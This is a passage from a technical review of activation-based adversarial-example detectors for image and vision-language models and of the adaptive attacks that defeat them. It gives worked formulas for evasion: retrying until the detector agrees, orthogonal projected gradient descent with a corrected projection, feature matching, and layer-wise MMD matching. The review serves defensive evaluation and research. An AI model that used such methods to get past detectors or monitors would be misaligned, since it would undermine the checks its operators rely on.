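The selected features also carried over to new kinds of image better than raw activations did, though not perfectly. In one test, SAEgis used features and a threshold chosen on medical images to check general images from a research competition. It caught all 100 images made with the recent FOA-Attack. The reported precision implies that it also flagged 22 of 100 clean images, although the target was 2%. A detector based on raw activations from the same layers flagged 78 of the clean images.

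VoteAlign addresses false alarms directly. For each image, Wan and Yang take the activations of CLIP's image encoder after blocks 4, 8 and 12. Three small models score them. One is a network that uses all three blocks, another is a linear model that uses the same three, and the last is a network that uses only block 12. In training, two of the models incur an extra penalty when the clean images with the highest scores come too close to attacked ones or overtake them. VoteAlign rescales the three scores and averages them into S(x). A separate linear support vector machine computes d(x), which is positive on the adversarial side of its boundary. VoteAlign raises an alarm only if

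S(x) > τ and d(x) > 0

where τ is the threshold from the Neyman–Pearson rule. Over ten complete refits, the second condition removed 62% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. NIC's two sets of models work almost as alternatives, so their false alarms add up. VoteAlign's tests must agree, so each can cancel the other's false alarms. The drawback is that an attacker who wants to escape VoteAlign has to pass only one of the two tests.

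All these detectors depend on the network they were built for. If its owner replaces the network, the activations change and the detector becomes useless. *GraphRectify* offers a way to keep most of it. The detector condenses four stages of the network into four lists of 128 numbers and learns how those lists relate to one another in clean and attacked images. When a new network arrives, the part that has learned these relations stays frozen, and only the conversion into lists is trained again. A further small network corrects each new list:

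ṽ = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

Here v_old is the list that the old network produces for the same image, and R is the correcting network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no number can change by more than 0.1. Every check requires more computation because the old network has to run alongside the new one.

Averaged over all tests, the transferred detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch on the new network. But training from scratch remained competitive when very little data was available, where one might hope reuse would help most.

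| Design | Images and network | Attacks | False positive rate | Detection | Did the designers attack the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTrace | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Six, up to 0.3 of the colour range | 1% | 89–99% when trained on the same attack | No |
| SAEgis, three layers combined | Two general image sets and one medical, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Three transfer attacks | Target of 2% | 91–100% on the same kind of images | No adaptive attack among the three |
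| VoteAlign | ImageNet, CLIP | Five, at 3/255 | Target of 0.1%, observed 0.027% | 99.48–100% | No, the attacks targeted the classifier alone |
| GraphRectify | CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN; three changes of network | Four, trained with PGD at 8/255 | All rates together (AUROC) | Higher on average than a new detector | Yes, with all four attacks |

The detection figures do not form a ranking, because the perturbation bounds, false positive rates and images all differ.

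### A trace the attacker cannot remove

All these designs assume that an attacker cannot cause an error without leaving a trace in the activations. An attack that changes the label must change the activations in the last layers, because the label depends on them. It is still an open question whether the changed activations must look abnormal.

Adversarial images arguably have to produce unusual activations. Suppose a picture of a cat is altered so that the network classifies it as a dog. The picture still looks like a cat, so the early layers should respond much as they do to cats, while the last layers must respond as they do to dogs. Somewhere in between, the activations have to differ from their normal pattern. But clean images vary too, and every threshold allows for that variation, so an attacker might spread the difference over many layers and keep it within the normal range in each.

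Most of the evidence for the assumption comes from testing detectors on attacks they were not trained on. VoteAlign was trained only on PGD, yet it caught 99.48% of successful images from APGD-DLR, a related attack that adjusts its step size and maximises a different loss. The strongest competing detector, TTP, which measures how padding an image changes the model's response, caught 95.56% of the PGD images but only 59.08% of the APGD-DLR images.

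Ben Hmida and colleagues tested NeuroTrace on a larger difference between training and test attacks. They trained it on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, then did the reverse. It caught 93% to 100% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%. The results differ by multiples of 3.33 percentage points, which suggests that each test used about 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, too few to measure a 1% rate with any precision.

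Whether a detector generalises to new attacks can depend on which layer its features come from. In one SAEgis test, the researchers selected features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on the newer M-Attack. The detector caught 35% of the attacked images with features from the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, 91% with features from the first vision block, and 99% with features from three layers together. The researchers suggest that attacks are more alike in fine texture, which the early layers respond to, than in their effect on the image's overall meaning.

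These experiments suggest that many attacks leave similar traces. But the attacks tested were designed only to fool the classifier, with no penalty for producing unusual activations. An attacker who knows about the detector can add that penalty. A detector that generalises to unseen attacks can therefore still fail against an informed attacker, however many standard attacks it has caught.

NIC learned only from clean images, so all 11 attacks were new to it, and it caught nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues then designed an attack with full knowledge of the detector. It tried to change the label while keeping the activations in every layer, and the outputs of every derived model, close to those of the original image. To defend against it, they had three randomised versions of the detector vote. The attack never succeeded under the usual limits on its settings, but without those limits it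 succeeded in 97% of attempts on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The attack succeeded, but each adversarial image took about 1,200 seconds to compute, compared with one second without a detector. Even against a single version of NIC, many of the resulting digits were no longer recognisable to a person. The experiment shows that an attacker can remove the trace, but not that they can do so within a strict perturbation bound.

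## Comparing a network with an altered copy of itself

A detector can also change some of a network's activations and check whether the network's label stays the same. AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), published in 2018, does this for face recognition. An attack on it followed in early 2019, and a 2025 study disputed what that attack had shown.

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built AmI for VGG-Face, a widely used network that recognizes more than 2,500 people. In their opening example, a barely visible change to a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher led the network to label her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth looked the same, so they could hardly explain the new label. Tao and colleagues inferred that attacks work through neurons that respond to patterns people don't perceive. If so, weakening the responses of those neurons and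 strengthening the responses of neurons tied to facial features should change the label of an attacked photograph but not of a clean one.

### Finding the neurons tied to a feature

To find the neurons that respond to, say, the nose, software first outlines the features in a face and a person labels the outlines. AmI then runs two tests. In the first, it pastes other people's noses into a photograph and records how much the output of each neuron j changes:

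Δ_swap(j) = |f_j(original face) − f_j(same face, another nose)|

A neuron passes if its change is larger than the median change in its layer. Tao and colleagues ran this test on ten photographs and took a majority vote.

In the second test, AmI pastes the original nose into photographs of other people. Only the nose now stays the same, so a neuron that tracks the nose should keep roughly the same output. A neuron passes if its change, Δ_keep(j), is no larger than the median for its layer. The neurons tied to the nose, which Tao and colleagues call its witnesses, are those that pass both tests:

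W = { j : Δ_swap(j) > median } ∩ { j : Δ_keep(j) ≤ median }

Both tests are needed to find neurons that respond to the nose. A neuron's response must change when the nose is replaced, and it must stay about the same when the rest of the face changes. A neuron that responds to overall skin tone may pass the first test, but it fails the second because its response also changes with the rest of the face. A neuron that hardly responds to faces passes the second test but fails the first. The replacement has to be a real nose because the network needs neurons that respond to differences between noses to recognise a person. Covering the nose with a black rectangle would instead pick out neurons that respond to a missing nose.

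Because the cut-off is the median, about half of a layer's neurons can pass each test, but few passed both. The layers of VGG-Face have 64 to 4,096 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron, yet no layer had more than 19 witnesses for any feature, and some had none.

Tao and colleagues tested the witnesses by training a small classifier that used only the witnesses' activations to predict whether a photograph contained the feature. Its accuracy on test images was 93.5% to 99%, depending on the feature, compared with 83% to 95.5% for a classifier that used one of the network's last layers instead. The witness-based classifier was also more accurate on photographs of different people from another collection, but by a smaller margin. The witnesses' activations therefore carry information about the features, but this test did not examine whether an attacker could change those activations too.

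### Building the altered copy

The altered copy has the same weights as the original network. AmI changes the activations as they pass from layer to layer. It reduces a non-witness neuron when the neuron's value v is above μ, the mean value of the witnesses in that layer:

v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(α·σ)) · v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values, and Tao and colleagues set α to 100. AmI increases every witness:

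v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(β·σ))) · v

Here min is the smallest value, and the published settings are ε = 1.15 and β = 60. The first term raises each witness by 15%. The second term adds at most another 100% of v, with a larger percentage for larger values. A smaller β makes this increase larger.

Suppose the values of the witnesses in a layer have a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a minimum of 1. A non-witness with a value of 4 falls 4% to 3.84, while a witness with a value of 3 rises 21% to 3.64. With β = 5 instead of 60, the same witness would rise 70% to 5.10.

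AmI also crops the edges of some non-witness channels and stretches what remains back to the original size. In one layer, for example, it crops a 28 by 28 grid of numbers to 24 by 24 before stretching it.

AmI raises an alarm if the original network and the altered copy identify different people. Unlike the detectors in the previous section, it produces no score, so its owner can't set the false positive rate by choosing a percentile. The rate depends on α, β and ε. Tao and colleagues report choosing β and ε on 100 clean photographs kept out of the test set.

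### The published results

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each. Two of the attacks add a visible patch or pair of glasses to the face. Three are Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attacks, which search for very small changes under the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. The other two are the fast gradient sign method and a version of it that takes several smaller steps.

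AmI caught 94% of the adversarial images on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean photographs. It also flagged 8.97% of 1,000 clean photographs from another collection. Feature squeezing, which reduces an image's colour depth, smooths it and checks whether the label changes, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32%.

Tao and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately:

| Version | Clean photographs flagged | Patch | Glasses | C&W attacks | Gradient sign attacks |
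|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses from the swap test only | 20.41% | 96–98% | 97% | 93–100% | 76–85% |
| Witnesses from the keep test only | 30.61% | 89–96% | 69–75% | 94–99% | 87–89% |
| Strengthening only | 2.33% | 8–19% | 16–19% | 76–100% | 41–46% |
| Weakening only | 7.87% | 94–97% | 71–76% | 83–99% | 86–87% |
| Full detector | 9.91% | 97–98% | 85% | 91–100% | 90–91% |

Using both tests to select witnesses cut the false positive rate by at least half. With only one test, AmI strengthens too many neurons, and the copy starts to misidentify clean faces.

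The poor result for strengthening alone is harder to reconcile with the theory, since the central idea was to make the facial features count for more. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why strengthening barely worked against patches and glasses when weakening did, given that only the ratio between the two groups of neurons should matter. Part of the answer may be the cropping and stretching, which the table counts as weakening. With α = 100, the weakening formula often changes a value by only a few percent, so much of the effect may come from the cropping. Tao and colleagues did not report a test that separates the effect of the formula from that of the cropping.

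They also removed the witnesses for one feature at a time. Detection mostly fell by less than five percentage points, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the false positive rate rose to 18% when either eye was left out, 21% without the mouth and 27% without the nose. AmI therefore depends on the full set of features, mainly to avoid false alarms.

None of the three reviewers asked how AmI would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

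### Retrying until both networks agree

Carlini (2019) answered the title question of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* with a one-word abstract, "No." To attack the detector, he picked a wrong identity at random and altered the photograph until the original network assigned that identity with high confidence. He ignored the altered copy during this step, then checked whether it gave the same wrong identity. If it didn't, he picked another identity and started again.

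Every photograph eventually evaded detection, after a median of 25 attempts, so the detection rate was 0%. The perturbation bound was 0.01 in L∞, less than a third of the usual 8/255. Carlini got this figure from AmI's designers in private correspondence, because their paper states no bound and doesn't specify which attackers the detector should withstand. The bound can't describe all of their own tests, since patches and glasses change some pixels by far more than 0.01.

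The 0% and the 94% conflict less than they appear to, because Tao and colleagues measured how often the detector catches a single image, whereas Carlini measured whether an attacker who keeps trying can find one that it misses. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean a chance of just under 3% each, so AmI would have flagged about 97% of Carlini's individual images, slightly more than in the original tests. Even at the published rate of 94%, an attacker would need a median of only about 11 independent attempts.

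How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can retry unnoticed. Carlini calls the attack defence-oblivious because the search for each image doesn't use the detector, but the attacker still has to check each image against it to know when to stop. An attacker with a copy of AmI, whose code is public, can run these checks in private. An attacker who had to submit each image to a working system would set off about two dozen alarms before succeeding. If that system locked after five rejections, the attacker's chance of success would be about 13%.

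The result also covers only untargeted attacks, in which any wrong identity will do. Someone trying to unlock a particular person's phone can't pick a new identity after each failure, and Carlini does not report testing that case. The paper does not give the number of photographs used to measure the 100% success rate. Carlini expected an attack designed against both networks to be just as successful and much more efficient, but did not build one.

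### Why agreement is weak evidence

Carlini's attack relies on high confidence. The C&W attacks control it with a setting called κ (kappa), which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduces as part of the quantity that the attacker minimises:

f(x′) = max( max{Z_i : i ≠ t} − Z_t , −κ )

Z_i is the network's score for class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. With κ = 0, this term stops improving once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes, whereas with κ = 20 it keeps improving until the target class leads by 20.

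An image made with κ = 0 therefore tends to lie very close to the decision boundary. The target might score 12.0 and the true identity 11.9, so almost any alteration to the network could reverse their order. If the target scores 32 and the true identity 12, the alteration has to change the gap by more than 20 to reverse it.

The C&W paper used κ = 0 for its main attacks. Tao and colleagues used the original C&W code and don't mention a higher setting, so many of their images may have been this fragile. That would help explain why strengthening alone caught most of the C&W images but few of the patches and glasses. It would also mean that AmI's success against these attacks depended less on facial features than on the images' closeness to the decision boundary, which Pu and colleagues' noise-based detector also relies on.

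High-confidence adversarial images made on one network can also fool another that shares no weights with it. The C&W paper describes two digit classifiers, each trained on a different half of the data. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the rate at which adversarial images made on one classifier also fooled the other rose steadily to nearly 100%. *TREND* (2020) found the same link between confidence and transfer, but the images had to be changed more. AmI's two networks are far more alike than these classifiers, since they share every weight and differ only in how AmI rescales and crops some activations. A change that strongly pushes one towards a wrong identity is therefore likely to push the other the same way.

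Removing part of a network doesn't necessarily make it independent of the original. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested pruned networks, which lack some of the original's weights, on adversarial images made with a different network. The pruned networks were about as vulnerable as the full versions.

An image whose label changes when the network is altered is suspicious. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018), random changes to a network flipped the labels of adversarial images much more often than those of normal ones. But an unchanged label doesn't show that the image is safe. The network may have relied on the person's eyes and nose, or the attacker may have pushed the image far past the decision boundary. Feature squeezing also looks for disagreement between outputs and has the same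 weakness. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) defeated it on two image collections by making the attacks stronger.

### The reply: a different β

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-ran both the original tests and Carlini's attack. (This is Qian Ma, not the Shiqing Ma who worked on AmI and NIC.) With the published β of 60, they could not reproduce AmI's detection rates. They could match them exactly, but only by choosing β separately for different attacks:

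| Attack | Published rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, two choices of target | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, two choices of target | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19 and 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Multi-step gradient sign | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the published accuracy came from tuning β for each attack. Their evidence shows only that their copy of AmI needed such tuning, and adjusting a setting this influential can match almost any detection rate. Tao and colleagues describe a single value, chosen on clean photographs, and the gap might also come from differences in software. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to use AmI, because the operator of a working system doesn't know which attack is coming and can't choose β to suit it.

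Ma and Ye used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 attack images. At β = 60, they found three that fooled both networks in the same way, confirming that the attack could work. When they lowered β to 5, AmI flagged all three. They suggest that Carlini's result depended on the default setting and that AmI can detect the attack when β is well chosen.

Their own counts undermine that defence:

| Original network | Altered copy | AmI's decision | β = 60 | β = 5 |
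|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No alarm | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Alarm | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong identity | No alarm | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Another wrong identity | Alarm | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the original network. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 attack images that the original network had classified correctly, which are false positives under Ma and Ye's own definitions. A detector that flagged 92% of images at random would catch all three of the reproduced images about 78% of the time.

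At β = 5, strengthening the witnesses nearly destroyed the altered copy's ability to recognise faces. The copy identified the right person in only 437 of 6,705 images (6.5%), while the original network was right in 80%. The two networks therefore disagreed about almost every image, so AmI raised an alarm for almost all of them. For the three reproduced images, the copy gave a wrong identity that differed from the original network's wrong answer.

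The 92% comes from 5,385 failed attacks, which still contain a perturbation and which some owners would want flagged, so it is not a false positive rate on clean photographs. Ma and Ye give no such rate at β = 5, although it is the most important figure for their defence of AmI. They criticise AmI's original evaluation for using only adversarial images, but Tao and colleagues tested clean photographs at β = 60 and reported the 9.91% and 8.97%.

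The two columns also can't cover the same images. Changing β has no effect on the original network, so it should make the same number of errors in both, but it makes 13 at β = 60 and 1,320 at β = 5. Ma and Ye write that 4,264 of the 6,705 attacks "were carried out successfully" at the default setting, yet the original network was right about all but 13 of those. The β = 60 results are therefore weak evidence of how often AmI catches a successful attack. Ma and Ye also didn't repeat Carlini's full procedure at β = 5, in which each photograph is retried until an attack gets through.

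### Different software, different answers

AmI's decisions also changed with the operating system and the deep learning framework, the software library that runs the network. Tao and colleagues first released AmI for Caffe and later added a PyTorch version. Ma and Ye list results for a handful of images in three environments. On Linux with Caffe, the original network and its altered copy both classified an image of person 1997 as 32, so AmI missed the attack. On a Mac with PyTorch, the original network classified the image as 32 but the altered copy classified it as 722, so AmI raised an alarm. In all, AmI detected none of the four listed attacks on Linux with Caffe and two of four on the Mac with PyTorch.

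These numbers are too small to give a detection rate for either environment, and the Linux and Mac environments differ in both framework and operating system. Ma and Ye suspect that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy, and so can label the same photograph differently before AmI alters anything.

Software problems affect many published defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tried to run the code for 211 papers on defences against adversarial examples and succeeded with 46. They allowed a few hours for each, and most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions.

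## Attacks that take the activation detector into account

In his attack on AmI, Carlini used the detector only to check finished images. An attacker with a full copy of a detector can also use it to guide the search. The network computes its activations from the pixels, and an activation detector computes its score from the activations, so the score is a function of the pixels, just as the classifier's loss is. If every step is differentiable, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score and change the pixels to lower it.

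### One search with two goals

The attacker needs a wrong label and a low detector score from the same image. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, write the usual joint objective as

minimise L(f, x′, t) + λ · g(x′), with x′ inside the perturbation bound

The loss L is low when the classifier f gives x′ the wrong label t. The detector flags an image when its score g is above 0. The weight λ sets how much the detector's score counts in the search compared with the label.

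A weighted sum can reach one goal and miss the other. Suppose an image has two pixels and the attacker may change each by at most 1. Call the changes a and b. The network gives the wrong label when C is below 0, and the detector stays silent when D is below 0:

C = 1 − 2a − b
D = 3a − b − 1

The clean image has C = 1 and D = −1, so it gets the right label and no alarm. The weighted sum is

C + λD = (1 − λ) + (3λ − 2)·a − (1 + λ)·b

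To make this as small as possible, the attacker always sets b to 1, but the best value of a depends on λ:

| Choice | a | b | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 2/3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Wrong label, but an alarm |
| λ above 2/3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −5 | No alarm, but the right label |
| A point the sum does not favour | 0.4 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Wrong label and no alarm |

When λ is exactly 2/3, a drops out of the sum, so the sum can't be used to decide how to change that pixel. A successful attack exists, but no value of λ leads to it.

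Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste. In the second row, the attacker has used up the allowed change by pushing D down to −5, when any value below 0 would have been enough. Real networks are not linear, so some λ often does work, but the attacker has to find it, and the best value may change during the search. A failed joint attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is secure.

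### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied, three of which use the classifier's internal activations. The first attached another neural network to an early layer of the classifier. The second reduced the activations of each convolutional layer to their main directions of variation and passed them to a chain of linear classifiers, any of which could reject the image. The third measured how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the last hidden layer, and rejected images in sparse regions.

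To attack the second-network design, Carlini and Wagner treated the alarm as one more class. If the classifier has N classes with scores Z_F, and the detector's score Z_D is positive for an alarm, the extra class scores

G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Suppose the highest class score is 10. A detector score of 0.5 gives the alarm class a score of 15, making it the predicted class, while a detector score of −0.5 gives it only 5, leaving the original prediction in place. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on this combined classifier and aim for any wrong class except the alarm. The formula also keeps the two goals on a similar numerical scale, which makes the search easier.

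The attack on the density detector first found an ordinary adversarial image, then adjusted it to reduce a penalty for low density. The penalty disappeared once the image's density exceeded the median for training images, which meant that the image scored as more typical than half the training set.

The table adds a fourth detector, which switches off random neurons and checks whether the output varies. It uses outputs rather than activations, but it resisted the attacks best. Distances are average L2 distances from the original image, and an ordinary attack is one designed without regard to the detector.

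| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Second network on an early layer | Not designed for it | Caught 81% of ordinary attacks but flagged 28% of clean images; informed attack raised the distance from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Chain of classifiers | First stage caught 62% of ordinary attacks and flagged 37% of clean images | First stage caught 56% and flagged 40% |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Caught ordinary attacks; informed attack raised the distance from 2.05 to 3.81 | Failed against ordinary attacks |
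| Random switching-off of neurons | Caught 75% of ordinary attacks; informed attack raised the distance from 2.05 to 3.68 | Caught 95% of ordinary attacks; informed attack needed about five times the distance |

The density detector forced the attacker to make changes on MNIST that people could begin to notice. It was useless on CIFAR-10, because the adversarial image lay in a denser region than the original 80% of the time. Success on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on photographs. Even with the fivefold increase in the last row, the CIFAR-10 changes remained invisible.

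That last detector also shows how easily a tester can overrate a defence. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the extra-class formula, and it still caught 60% of their images. Its score came from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so the search could not balance its goals well. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and looked for an image that fooled them on average. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

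An attacker who knows how a detector was built doesn't need its exact parameters to evade it. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the second-network detector on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tried the images on the other. On MNIST, 84% of the images also evaded the second copy, and this rose to 98% for high-confidence images, which had 28% more distortion. The attacker still had access to the classifier in this test. Against the density detector, an attacker who estimated density from a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with no extra distortion.

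### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 most defence papers included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened every one. Five of these defences, including one for speech recordings, worked by rejecting suspicious inputs. In most cases the adaptive attack in the defence's own paper had used a poorly chosen objective.

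One of the five detectors rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. The designers' attack added up four losses. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image and used binary search along the straight line between it and the original to find a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

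A more general method, feature matching, bears directly on activation detectors. The attacker picks a genuine image x_t of another class and minimises

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the list of numbers that the network produces at a chosen layer. If the match is close, any statistic that a detector computes from that layer will also be close to its value for a genuine image. The attacker needs no separate term for the detector.

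*The Odds are Odd* presents a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a perturbation size of 8/255. The detector detects PGD images because their confidence is unusually high, and C&W images because they are unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by making adversarial images match the class scores of a genuine photograph, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the rate fell to 0%. The same method, applied to an intermediate layer, succeeded every time against a CIFAR-10 classifier that builds on that layer's features and rejects unusual outputs.

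One detector kept some of its accuracy under a stronger attack. It uses a separate network for each class, trained to reject attacked images from the other classes, and the training already includes attacks on these networks. The designers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong class was easiest, but an attacker needs a high score from the network for the class that the classifier predicts. Correcting the attack cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another, at a false positive rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower these figures much further.

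### Trapdoors and steps that do not conflict

To control where the attacker's search ends up, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plant a weakness, called a trapdoor, in the network for each label they want to protect. They add a small pattern to some training images and give those images the protected label, so the network learns to associate the two. An attacker who follows the gradient towards that label should find the trapdoor before any natural weakness.

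The owner then runs images with the pattern through the network and averages their activations in a late layer. This average is the trapdoor's signature, φ. The detector compares it with the activations h(x) of each new image and raises an alarm if

h(x) · φ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖) > τ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers have the network but not the detector, and argued that an owner could replace both the trapdoor and the detector after a leak.

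The honeypot defense caught standard attacks almost perfectly, but a joint attack broke it. Carlini (2020) first used a weighted sum in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* and had to tune the weight λ by hand; 5 was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked. This lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The defense's designers had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why the results differed.

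His second attack needs no weight. Whenever the image still has the right label, the attack takes a step to change the label. Once the label is wrong, it takes steps to lower the detector's score. A step towards one goal can undo progress on the other, so Carlini removed from each label-changing step the part that would affect the detector's score.

The calculation is short. Let u be the gradient of the classifier's loss and v the gradient of the detector's score, both of which the attacker wants to descend. Subtract some multiple k of v from u to get a direction p = u − k·v that is at right angles to v:

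(u − k·v) · v = 0, so k = (u · v) / ‖v‖²

p = u − [(u · v) / ‖v‖²] · v

A small step of −α·p changes the detector's score by about −α·(p · v), which is zero because p · v = 0. It changes the classifier's loss by about −α·(p · u), which equals −α‖p‖² because u = p + k·v. The loss therefore falls unless p is zero, which happens only when u and v lie along the same line. In that case, no direction lowers the loss without also changing the detector's score.

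In the two-pixel example, u = (−2, −1) and v = (3, −1), so u · v = −5 and ‖v‖² = 10, which gives k = −0.5 and p = (−0.5, −1.5). One step with α = 0.5 changes the pixels by a = 0.25 and b = 0.75. Then C = −0.25 and D = −1, so the network gives the wrong label and the detector's score hasn't changed. In a real network both gradients change after every step, so the attacker recalculates them and the cancellation is only approximate.

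Both papers misprint the formula, so implementations of the attack should use the version above. Carlini divides by ‖u‖‖v‖, which gives a right angle only if the gradients have equal length, and Bryniarski and colleagues swap the two gradients in the projection.

With these steps, Carlini lowered the AUROC to 0.02 within the original bound of 8/255. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the adversarial images. Hiding the signature φ didn't help because the trapdoor pulls ordinary adversarial images towards it. An attacker can estimate φ by averaging the activations of a batch of these images. The whole attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code.

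Shan and colleagues acknowledged in their final paper that attacks tailored to the trapdoor weaken it, and they changed the design to use extra randomness and more layers. Carlini did not test that version.

Bryniarski and colleagues turned the method into a general attack, orthogonal projected gradient descent, which applies the projection to steps towards either goal. A simpler variant, selective descent, switches between the two goals without the projection. They chose a random wrong label for each image and counted an attack as successful only if the image was given that label and the detector did not flag it. The table gives success rates with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images.

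| Detector | What it examines | Designers' tests, bound 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | Activations | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | Activations | At most 13% | 37.4% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Outputs of two networks | At most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis features | Pixels | 3% | 98.8% | Not run | 100% |

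Both activation detectors failed completely at the usual bound. At the smaller bound, dense-layer analysis was still somewhat effective, and the plain selective attack did much better against it than the orthogonal attack did, so a tester should try both. Even when the detectors were strict enough to flag half of all clean images, the orthogonal attack at 8/255 succeeded 92% of the time against trapdoors and 72% of the time against dense-layer analysis.

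The designers of both activation detectors confirmed that the images evaded their systems. The trapdoor detector in this test ignored randomly selected neurons, which matches part of the amendment made after Carlini's attack. The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a small neural network to calculate gradients.

### Matching natural activations at every layer

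These attacks each target one known detector. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) instead targets the assumption, common to many detectors, that adversarial images produce statistically unusual activations.

They built the attack to defeat detectors that inspect a whole set of images at once, which have more evidence to work with than detectors that see one image. Such a detector can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar the members of two sets are to each other and to the members of their own set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the MMD is close to zero. The attack changes a batch of images together and minimises

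γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(natural images, altered images) + Σⱼ L(f, xⱼ′, tⱼ)

The first sum runs over the network's layers and the second over the images. The natural images come from the target classes, and γ has the same role as λ.

To evade detection, the attack had to target every layer. When Kaya and colleagues attacked only the fifth layer of a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, tests on that layer flagged 3% of sets of 100 images, but tests on the fourteenth layer still flagged all of them. With all layers in the objective, the network gave 97% of the images the intended wrong label, and tests on individual layers flagged at most 3% of the sets. Sets of 30 were enough to detect ordinary PGD images.

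There was still a trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. With γ = 1, every image fooled the classifier, but a specialised detector flagged 20% of sets of 300 images. With γ = 32, 97% of images fooled the classifier and the detector flagged 6% of sets. With γ = 128, the detector flagged almost no sets, but only 58% of images fooled the classifier.

The same images also defeated four detectors that examine one image at a time, although Kaya and colleagues had not adapted the attack to any of them. The density detector from the 2017 study had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 95% of PGD images, but 95% of clean images to catch the same share of the new ones, which is no better than random guessing. For the other three detectors, the share of clean images flagged rose from 34% to 92%, from 56% to 88%, and from 83% to 90%.

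This is strong evidence that an altered cat need not look abnormal at any single layer. But the attack makes each layer look natural separately, and Kaya and colleagues found that an altered image tends to resemble different natural images at different layers. Detectors such as NIC check for that kind of mismatch between neighbouring layers. Kaya and colleagues did not test NIC, so the attack may need another term to beat it.

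The attack is also weaker when the attacker lacks access to the target network. When images made on one ResNet-50 were sent to another, only 46% fooled it, and tests on the most revealing layer flagged 84% of sets of 100 images. More data also helps the defender. With 1,000 adversarial images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing, the specialised detector flagged the attack 78% of the time, though few network owners would have that many examples.

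### Choosing the test at random

The retrying that defeated AmI can work against any fixed detector the attacker has a copy of. To prevent this, *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* proposes building a large bank of small tests and drawing a few at random for each image.

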